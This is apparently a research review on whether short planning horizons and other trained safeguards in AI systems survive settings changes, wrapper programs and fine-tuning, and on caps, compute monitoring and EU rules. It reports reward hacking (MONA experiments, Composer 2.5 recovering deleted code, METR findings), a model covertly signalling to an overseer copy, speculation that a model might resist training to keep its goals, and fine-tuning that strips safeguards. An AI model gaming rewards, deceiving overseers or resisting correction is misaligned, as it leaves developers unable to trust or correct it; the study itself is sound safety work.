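The length of a step matters even more once users can change settings. In MONA, a step lasts until the agent next receives a reward or a response from its environment, however much the model thinks or writes in between. The MONA paper advises developers to keep steps too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one. A deployer who raises the thinking budget, or lets an agent send a long script where it used to send one command, makes each step larger. The weights and the one-step horizon stay the same, but one step can now contain a plan that used to take many steps.

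### A later check on MONA

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined results the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version of the camera experiment. The ordinarily trained agent hacked its reward 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA agent hacked its reward 0.0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath reran the version without a network but did not repeat the full training behind these figures.

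Those agents received ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. Real overseers make mistakes, so Heath replaced the ideal approval with two small trained classifiers. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and Heath used the difference as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

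This is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most of them only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

### From training horizon to goal horizon

A model may come to care about outcomes later than any that affected its training. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, that span cannot exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens later.

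In his example, a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of collecting coins within ten minutes or the goal of collecting coins for all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why the longer goal might emerge. A goal such as "solve this problem" has no natural time limit, so the model would have to learn the limit in addition to the goal. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, in which case a limit learned in training may not correspond to a fixed amount of real time.

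The main counterargument is that training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within a century. It gets a poor score, and training makes such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts on purpose, by offering the coin collector more coins later in exchange for fewer now and penalising it if it accepts.

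This remedy works best before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might turn down the offer so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith thinks long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, though he calls part of this intuition hazy, and he suggests training on shorter tasks to reduce the risk. On this view, a short training horizon makes short-term goals more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

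The distinction also limits how much premise 4 can help. If training leaves a model with long-term goals that nobody intended, those goals are also in the weights and would persist through a change of settings, just as short-sightedness would. A tight thinking budget might then limit how well the model can pursue those goals, and a user who raised it would remove a useful restraint.

### The overseer's foresight

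MONA relies on an overseer to judge which actions will be useful later, and this brings long-term considerations back into training. The approval term plays the same role as the leaf value in a planner of depth 1. In the workshop example, an overseer who understood the machine would approve of starting to build it, so a worker trained one step at a time would learn to do so, while Holtman's agent with a short enough cap never would.

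If the supervisor has perfect foresight, the one-step limit does not change what the agent learns to do. *MONA* proves that if approval equals the true long-term value under the best policy, the trained agent is as good as one trained on the whole future. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a supervisor perfectly predicts how many coins an action will bring and rewards it at once, the update is the same as if the supervisor had waited to count them. A company might deliberately use such predictions to reward a model each day for decisions that seem good for next year's profit. If this works, the model learns to pursue next year's profit, although no update depended on the actual profit.

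The DeepMind team replies that the source of the foresight matters. A MONA agent learns long-term strategies only as far as an overseer can see why each step is useful, so it will also miss good strategies that no overseer understands. The team doubts that MONA could have learned AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder.

The reply fails if the overseer judges actions by their results. In one variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the copy's score as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through tone, and the cheating returned. An overseer who waits for the real outcome of every action before approving it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

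A network trained with MONA may therefore plan for the distant future in ways that resemble what its overseers approved. The learned preference for such plans remains in the weights when a user changes the settings. That may be a valuable safeguard, but it differs from the short horizon Holtman proposed.

### Planners built around a short-sighted network

A user can also write a long-horizon planner around a short-horizon network without changing the network's weights. Suppose a network trained at γ = 0 has learned only the immediate rewards in the workshop: 1 for working by hand, 0 for building and 3 for running a finished machine. The user writes a planner that simulates eight steps and adds up the network's estimates. Over eight steps, building and running the machine earns more than working by hand, as it did for the undiscounted planner, so the system builds the machine.

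This takes more skill than raising a thinking budget. The planner needs a model of what each action leads to, and the network's estimates have to be accurate in situations that may have been rare in training. A network that never finished a machine in training might not have learned that a machine yields 3. If the network also proposes the actions, it may never propose building one.

These obstacles are smaller with language models, which learn much about long-term consequences from text before any reinforcement learning begins. Planners such as FLARE already use a language model to simulate and score possible futures, and a deployer can run such a search on a hosted model through an outer loop. A user may not even need a search program, because a model trained with a one-step horizon can still write a five-year plan in a single response.

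### Networks with an adjustable discount factor

Some networks let users change the horizon after training. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues trained networks that estimate value under many discount factors (γ) at once, with a separate output for each. They wanted to imitate how people and animals discount the future, steeply at first and then more slowly. Other designs give the network γ as an input, alongside the state.

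In the workshop, a program that reads the output for γ = 0.8 would work by hand, and one that reads the output for γ = 0.95 would build the machine. Whoever writes the program can choose either output without further training. This resembles the length instruction in Aggarwal and Welleck's model.

The range of horizons still depends on training. A network that has learned values only for discount factors up to 0.8 can't be relied on at 0.99, so a developer who wants a short horizon to last should avoid training long ones at all. Removing the long-horizon outputs before release would prevent users from simply switching to them, but the rest of the network would still contain whatever it had learned when those outputs were trained.

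### What lasts when only the settings change

When users don't change the weights, premise 4 holds for what the network has learned, but not generally for how far ahead the complete system looks. The evidence for the different parts of the premise varies widely.

| Part of the system | Effect of changing settings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The outcomes that shaped the weights | None | True by definition |
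| The behaviour that training produced | Longer thinking or larger steps may bring out different behaviour | *MONA* tested three environments, but did not raise a thinking budget after training |
| A short goal horizon | Lasts if training produced one | Experiments by Krueger and colleagues on very simple agents; mostly argument for language models |
| A discount factor or step limit in a planner | The user can change it at once | Follows from the code; in Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon led to cheating |
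| Short-sightedness of the complete system | Lost if the user adds a planner that looks further ahead | The workshop calculation; existing planners for language models |

The most useful experiment not yet done would be to train a language model with a short time horizon, then raise its thinking budget and number of steps, and measure whether it starts to give up immediate results for later ones.

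Many current agents may have no short horizon to preserve. The MONA team recommended in 2025 against using its method on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking by other means. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites findings by the evaluator METR that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. In one test the review describes, the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and still 70 percent when the prompt asked for no reward hacking. Meanwhile, much of the research that *The Horizon Gap* surveys aims to make training work over longer tasks, which lengthens the training horizon.

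## Whether a trained horizon survives further training by users

Someone who has a model's weights can change them, including any short planning horizon the developer trained into them. Premise 4 holds for such users only if the trained horizon survives fine-tuning as well as changes to settings.

A user who wants a short-sighted system to look further ahead can change a setting, write a program around the model, fine-tune the model, or train a new one. The first two leave the weights unchanged, though the second can still make the complete system far-sighted. Training a new model discards the old one along with its horizon, so removing the horizon never has to cost more than training a new model. Fine-tuning usually costs far less.

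### What the four changes cost

Changing a setting requires only extra computation. In AISI's hacking tests, runs with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A program around the model makes many calls to it, and someone has to write that program, but ready-made parts reduce the work. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) describes a separately trained planner that can give any agent an overall plan to carry out.

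The price of fine-tuning varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for the low end. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens to test a safeguard. The fine-tuning used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The technical report on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek, 2025) assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for a somewhat less powerful processor. At that price, the fine-tuning would cost about $70.

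Teaching a small model to handle longer tasks doesn't take much data either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,198 examples of successful work and about 1,000 practice tasks. The models could make up to 60 tool calls per task.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is at the high end. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it retrained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor later retrained Kimi K2.5 again, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, to produce Composer 2.5. According to the newsletter *Model Drop*, from Handy AI, 85 percent of the compute budget for that version went into Cursor's own training. Even so, *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor's next model, which it is training from scratch, will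 use ten times as much total compute.

| Change | Computing cost | Skill | New data | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A setting | Extra tokens; about $10 for an average run in AISI's tests | Almost none | None | The provider, if it hosts the model; otherwise only the user |
| A program around the model | Extra tokens for many calls | Programming | None, unless the user trains a planner | As above |
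| Fine-tuning | About $70 for the small model that O'Brien and colleagues tested; a company's training budget for Composer 2.5 | Machine learning | About 2,200 examples and tasks for small models; far more for Composer 2.5 | The provider, if it hosts the training; otherwise only the user, unless the new weights become public |
| Training anew | About 1,800 times as many tokens as fine-tuning in the same small-model test | A specialist team | Hundreds of billions of tokens, even for a small model | Probably suppliers of chips or computing power, for a large model |

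Developers are unlikely to notice what people do with downloaded weights unless those people publish the results. A survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), points to thousands of publicly shared models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model descends from which, but they need both sets of weights. Outsiders know the ancestry of Composer 2.5, which runs only inside Cursor's product, because Cursor disclosed it.

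### A game-playing agent with a longer horizon

The most direct evidence that further training can lengthen a horizon comes from Dota 2, a team video game that lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the game. The paper gives the system's training horizon in seconds of play, calculated as the length of one step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ.

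The team took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued training copies of it with different horizons. Copies with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes. The gains shrank towards the top of that range. One copy continued training at 180 seconds for comparison, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

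A horizon of 12 minutes requires γ to be about 0.9998. Someone with the whole training system can therefore also change the training horizon by editing a number in a program, but the change has no effect until they have run the training.

The experiment is a limited test of premise 4. It measured how often the agents won, not how far ahead they were trying to influence events. OpenAI had chosen the 180-second horizon for practical reasons and had not tried to keep it short, and it could generate unlimited new experience by running the game. Still, the agent's earlier training did not stop it from benefiting when later rewards were given more weight. That training may even have helped, since the team expected a skilled agent, but not a beginner, to plan over long horizons.

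Earlier training can leave lasting limits of another kind. Over ten months, OpenAI changed the agent's network or its version of the game more than twenty times and resumed training after each change. The team then trained a second agent from scratch on only the final network and game version. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new agent won over 98 percent of its games against the old one. The old agent had adapted to every change with further training, but its performance had levelled off at a lower standard. A model trained with a short horizon and then retrained to remove it might likewise plan less well than one that never had it.

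### Language models trained for longer tasks

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives a language model a short goal horizon and then tests whether fine-tuning lengthens it. The closest work is the routine training of existing models for longer tasks.

Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 on more code, then using reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. When a task grew too long for the model's context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward applied to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so the quality of the finished code affected how the model learned to write summaries much earlier in the task. Scores rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2 on Cursor's own benchmark, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench.

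*KLong* (2026) similarly trains an open-source agent with time limits that increase during reinforcement learning. The agent substantially outperformed strong baselines on extremely long tasks.

These scores show that the models got better at long tasks, but not that they began to give weight to later outcomes. Kimi K2.5 was also already a capable agent before this training, and nobody had made it short-sighted. However, rewarding a whole task at the end lengthens the training horizon by definition, so anyone who trained a MONA model this way would restore the incentive that MONA had removed.

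Cursor saw some of the behaviour such an incentive can produce. In one kind of task, it deleted a feature from a program and had Composer 2.5 rebuild it. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover some of the deleted code. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both cases. The company attributes such reward hacking to creating synthetic tasks on a large scale, not to the longer horizon.

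### Time preferences that shift without training

Ordinary language models already express preferences about the distant future. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discount the future several times less steeply than people do, though their preferences are unstable across contexts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that turning the thinking setting on or off also changes how Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chooses between money now and more money later.

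People who can change a model's activations while it runs can produce a much larger shift. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared the activations of Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers to the same questions, and used the average difference as a direction. They then pushed the activations one way or the other along this direction while the model answered new questions, without changing any weights.

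In one test, they asked the model whether to take a sum of money now or a larger one after a delay of between an hour and ten years. They estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent between the two. Averaged over all the delays, this ratio at one layer was 2.67 with no push, 8.34 with the strongest push towards the short term, and 1.12 with the strongest push towards the long term. At a delay of ten years, the ratios under the two pushes differed by a factor of more than 56. The true difference is probably larger, because the model pushed towards the short term always took the immediate money, even when the later sum was a hundred times as large, the highest multiple tested.

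The model was giving advice about a user's money, so its answers do not show what it would act to bring about itself. Mráz and Shenk also warn that the direction may capture other differences between the two sets of answers, such as how abstract they are. But pushing the model along this direction affected more than its stated preferences. On a travel-planning benchmark, a moderate push towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the model's itineraries passed, while a push towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term push made the plans worse, perhaps because it made the model's writing less coherent.

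This weakens premise 4 even on its narrow reading, which covers only changes that leave the weights alone. Software that alters activations runs alongside the model, much like a thinking-token limiter. Holders of open weights can add it, but customers of a hosted model usually can't. It is unknown whether a similar change to activations would work on a model deliberately trained to be short-sighted.

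### Trained habits of length

How long a model thinks is also a trained habit, though it differs from how far ahead the model's goals lie. Developers have both increased and decreased thinking length.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a penalty for long responses, to keep down costs and delays. It also developed a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced penalty, to explore what longer thinking could achieve. Speciale scored higher on all eight benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison and used between 1.4 and 2.3 times as many tokens. These are four of them:

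| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% with 16,000 tokens | 96.0% with 23,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.3% with 27,000 | 84.5% with 45,000 |
| Codeforces (programming) | Rating of 2386 with 42,000 | Rating of 2701 with 77,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4% with 7,000 | 85.7% with 16,000 |

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added training material and a reward method for mathematical proofs. DeepSeek describes Speciale as a separately trained variant, not as a finished V3.2 retrained to think for longer. The case therefore shows that a developer can train a model to have a different habit, but it is weak evidence that an established habit is easy to remove.

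The distinction hardly mattered to users. Willison notes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that DeepSeek released both versions as open weights under a permissive licence. Users who wanted the longer-thinking model could download it, and DeepSeek had already paid for the training. DeepSeek spent more than 10 percent as much on post-training as on pretraining, far more than most users could afford.

There is better evidence of an established habit changing in the opposite direction. *DLER* (2025) describes training a finished open-weight model of 7 billion parameters for 450 more steps with a penalty for length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared the retrained model with the original on four benchmarks and found that the retrained model's responses were 59 to 77 percent shorter. On the benchmark where the original scored 52.4, average length fell from 13,213 tokens to 3,272 and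 the score fell to 49.5. Scores fell on one other benchmark and rose slightly on the remaining two. A few hundred steps were enough to change a strong habit with little loss of ability, at least in a small model.

### How long trained safeguards last

Researchers have tested the durability of other trained properties far more thoroughly, above all the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences to protect their safeguards. They scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and counted only modifications that reduced the model's performance on a general test by at most 10 percent. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification.

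Developers often report that their defences against fine-tuning withstand thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that in other researchers' tests, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this more laborious.

The most durable results so far come from keeping knowledge out of a model in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from their models' training data, using a keyword list and, in some versions, a classifier that reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version discarded about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the total computation and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000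 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps very many, since someone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, while the computing cost perhaps $70. The protection is also incomplete, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt.

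Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge, but a safeguard added after training soon stopped working. If a trained horizon is as fragile as that safeguard, a company could lose it while adapting a model for an unrelated purpose.

### Missing knowledge and missing far-sightedness

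No one has measured whether a short horizon would withstand further training as well as missing knowledge does, or wear off as quickly as a trained refusal. Research on filtering training data offers a clue. Filtering out specialised biology has made models resist fine-tuning, but filtering out toxic text has not reliably done so. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, but not for propensities, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

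A language model's short horizon looks more like a propensity than a gap in knowledge. To restore missing knowledge, someone has to find the facts and train the model on them. A model with a short horizon would still have what it learned about long-term consequences from histories, business plans and novels, and a developer could hardly filter all of that out and still have a useful model. A user would then need only a reward that favours later outcomes, because the model would already have the abilities to pursue them. According to earlier research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and further fine-tuning can remove that wrapper.

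One objection to this inference is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs. Suppose the short-sighted worker in the workshop starts each building step with a probability of 1 percent, and that an interrupted machine is worthless. The chance of completing five building steps in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.95 would make the machine worth building, but the worker would finish one too rarely to learn from it. Thorough short-horizon training could therefore survive further training by making long plans extremely rare.

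That protection is probably weak in a language model, because a user can prompt it to make long plans or train it on examples of them before starting reinforcement learning. The small tool-using models learned from 1,198 successful runs before their reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek used prompts for a similar purpose when it taught V3.2 to reason while using tools. The prompted behaviour was unreliable, but it occurred often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

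The objection is stronger for a network trained only under a short horizon, because it may never have learned what a finished machine yields. Its user has to supply new experience. OpenAI could do this in Dota 2 by running more games, but a user without a good simulator would face something closer to the data problem that protects the filtered models.

### A difference of kind or of cost

For customers who can only use a hosted model, planning caps and trained horizons differ in kind. These customers may be able to raise the cap, but they cannot retrain the horizon because they have no access to the weights. They can still build a far-sighted program around the model. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the difference depends on what training it permits.

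Holders of open weights can change a cap in seconds for free, but removing a trained horizon takes data, expertise and computing. The computing could cost anywhere from tens of dollars for a small model to a company's training budget for one of the largest. These figures come from training for other purposes, so they are only a rough guide, but they give no reason to expect that removing a horizon would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

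The difference in cost may not matter to the users with the most to gain. A company like Cursor retrains an open-weight model for long tasks because its customers want them done. If the model had a short horizon, that training could lengthen it at no extra cost, even if nobody at the company knew the horizon was short.

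## How a planning cap could be made to hold

Whoever controls the machines a model runs on decides whether its planning cap stays in place. For a hosted model that is the provider, and for downloaded weights it is usually the user. Researchers and regulators have proposed ways to give other people some of that control, or to limit the harm once a cap is removed.

### Ceilings on hosted models

A provider can refuse requests above a chosen limit, as Google already does with thinking budgets on some models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run and rates how ready each one is, mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of the twenty, including usage limits and counts of thinking tokens, have a commercial basis in at least one major provider's products.

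Providers set today's usage limits to manage capacity, billing and abuse, and the limits are too loose to work as planning caps. According to Ansari, an Anthropic customer in May 2026 could send 30,000 tokens a minute at the lowest paid level and up to 10 million a minute at a higher level. At the lower rate, a customer could use the 30 million tokens needed for AISI's simulated corporate attack in less than 17 hours. A rate limit only slows a long plan down, so a provider that wanted to cap planning would also have to limit the total number of tokens for each task or customer.

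A planning cap set by the provider binds deployers and their users. Its main weakness is that it doesn't bind the provider, which may raise it to win customers from a competitor. Customers can also spread their work over several accounts or providers.

Ansari rated how well the twenty mechanisms would hold up against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, because almost all of them depend on whoever runs the platform cooperating. Only three, including rate limits, offered even partial protection against such a deployer. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed with five.

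### Limits on access to computing power

Someone who has downloaded a large model still needs powerful chips to run it, and many people rent them from cloud companies. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider what those companies could do. They could check customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual surges in inference.

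Each option has problems. Critics have argued that identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Scanning the work of customers who run their own models on rented hardware may require new techniques for examining data without exposing it. Surges in computation are useful evidence only if dangerous work uses far more of it than ordinary work, and Goemans and colleagues are unsure that it does. Ordinary software tasks can already take millions of tokens, so heavy use is a poor sign of bad intentions. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. For example, if a classifier flagged dangerous content during a surge, the company might have grounds to inspect that customer's logs. They add that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether this is feasible commercially, technically or legally.

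These measures apply to people who rent chips but not to people who own them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that inference is easier to spread over many locations than training, which weakens customer checks, monitoring of data centres and export controls on chips. Some networks already split a single request among computers owned by different people. A model that runs on someone's own machine, with no connection to a supervised service, has no outside monitor.

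For those users, the chip may be the only remaining point of control. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most chip-based controls are designed for training. FlexHEG, a proposed design still at an early stage, would let a chip prove that it had not carried out certain operations, and this could in principle extend to inference.

### When capability depends on who can pay

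Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a more hopeful argument about open weights. He considers a future in which training levels off, most further progress comes from spending more on inference, and the best performance takes, say, 100 times as much inference as before. Anyone could download the weights for free, but every user would have to pay for 100 times as much computation on each task. For a large business, this would cost far more than it saved by not training a model. Open weights would therefore matter somewhat less, for good and ill, and thieves would gain less from stealing the weights of a closed model. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the same claim without "somewhat".

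If Ord is right, cost acts as a planning cap that nobody has to enforce. But it mainly restrains people who want to use a model on a large scale. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs good results on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person can afford to spend heavily on each task, and more models are good enough at that level of spending.

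Falling prices weaken the argument further. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks with the cheapest model that reached a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. He also cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. A hundredfold increase in cost disappears in about 14 months at the 50-fold rate, and in a little over two years even at the 9-fold rate.

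All these figures are rough. When Ruiloba Portilla weighted his estimates by their precision, he got 32,000, or 27 if he left out one group of models. Much of the fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so a person who keeps running an old download saves less, though they can usually download a newer one. Cost may keep a given capability away from most people for a year or two, while those who can pay have it from the start.

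### Licence terms

Developers could use the licence for open weights to forbid people from running the model above a certain budget or retraining it for longer tasks. Established companies would probably comply because they have reputations and assets to lose. But developers rarely see what happens on other people's machines, and a person planning a crime would ignore the licence.

European law gives developers a reason to leave planning caps out of their licences. The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence restricts how people use or modify it, though the licence may set terms on attribution and on redistribution under similar conditions. A developer whose licence capped planning, or banned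 users from retraining a short-horizon model to plan further ahead, would therefore lose the exemption.

This matters less for the most capable models, because the exemption doesn't cover models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

### Declaring the budget and testing at it

Regulators could instead assume that people will raise any cap they can, and assess how dangerous the system is with the cap raised. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026) proposes three rules on this basis. Its motivating example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

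Under the first rule, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call, and auditors would check this against signed technical specifications and logs. Under the second rule, developers would test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, including the largest one available to customers. The third rule would require full logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, which auditors could read on request. Developers would also have to disclose training methods that make written reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi argues that the EU could adopt all this through technical annexes, without a research breakthrough.

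A declared budget per call is easy to misread because, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. A useful declaration would have to include the longest series of calls the provider permits, and even that would not cover a customer who starts a new series from saved notes.

The rule on declared budgets also applies only where the provider controls the machines. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi asks only for disclosure in the model card, the document a developer publishes about a model. The developer can report the budgets at which it tested the model but cannot declare a maximum, because the people who download the weights choose their own budgets.

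The rules also don't cover distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a more capable one. The smaller model can learn to give answers that once took long reasoning, much as Google DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish's searches. A low reasoning budget then restricts the smaller model less.

#### Choosing a budget for the test

Without a maximum budget, testers need another way to decide how much computation to use. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting from a realistic threat and asking what someone could get out of the model with given resources and time. For example, a tester might assume a group with $10,000 and one month.

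A test of this kind goes out of date. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 50-fold in a year, what $10,000 bought during the test will cost $200 a year later. People also keep finding better scaffolding. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers watch public benchmarks and code repositories for new techniques, and retest their released models when any appear. They think forecasting could also help, though more with gains from inference, which follow fairly regular trends, than with gains from scaffolding.

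The developer has to run the tests and act on the results. Tests make safety depend less on a cap, though they do nothing to keep the cap in place. A developer who finds that a model is dangerous at a budget of 50 million tokens can add other safeguards or withhold the weights, whatever the default setting is.

### What EU law counts

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model can take on the duties of a provider. Under the indicative rule in the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate that computation, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

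Raising a thinking budget, deepening a search or adding an outer loop uses no training computation, so under this rule none of them triggers a provider's duties, however much they improve the system. The deployer may still have separate duties as the provider of an AI system built on the model.

The one-third rule is not conclusive. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a much larger budget can change what a system can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it justifies the rule entirely by the computation and data used in further training, so a deployer who only changes settings has little reason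 to expect enforcement action.

Many people who fine-tune a model also use far too little computation to become providers. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, would have needed roughly 600 times as much. If removing a trained horizon took a similar amount of computation to their fine-tuning, the person who did it would not become a provider. Cursor may be an exception. If its own training really took 85 percent of the computation behind Composer 2.5, it used more than five times as much as the original model needed.

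The Commission counts inference that feeds into training. When a developer generates 100 examples with a model and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. When a customer generates 100 answers and uses the best one, none of that computation counts.

#### Why thresholds leave inference out

A threshold based on training identifies potentially dangerous models, whoever uses them. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that adding inference would make the threshold depend on how each person uses a model, which is much harder to regulate. He suggests instead a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models whose developers have trained them to make good use of extra inference. Regulators could also rely on capability tests with large inference budgets, which he thinks the AI Act already permits.

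Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes amendments to the Act that apply from July 2026 as an effort to simplify it and reduce overlap with other rules. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold as in force, with no corresponding threshold for inference.

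#### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluators

The original developer has to anticipate what the deployer may do. The EU's Code of Practice explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this presumption a strong incentive. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act's rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

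Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that risk assessments should include the computing resources available at inference, as far as a provider can reasonably foresee them. The Code also requires evaluators to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Its suggested measures include adapting inference compute, rate limits and scaffolding, and fine-tuning the model, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An evaluator who followed these suggestions would test a model with its planning cap raised and could also try to train away a short horizon.

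Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions, one for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models "similarly safe" to a model that has already complied. Similarity is judged partly by comparing benchmark results, which depend on the token budget. Two models may score about the same with a small budget but very differently with a large one, because some models make much better use of extra tokens than others.

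Outside evaluators may also face caps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one company that gave evaluators higher usage limits than it gave customers but still capped their requests or tokens. The longest continuous access it had given any evaluator before a release lasted between three and five weeks, while users of the released model have much longer to experiment.

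### What an auditor can check

An auditor can read a planning cap from a settings file or a request, but the operator may change it a minute later. To check a cap over time, the auditor needs a record of every call and some reason to trust it. All four providers in Ansari's survey already count the tokens in each request, but an outside auditor has to take the provider's word for the counts.

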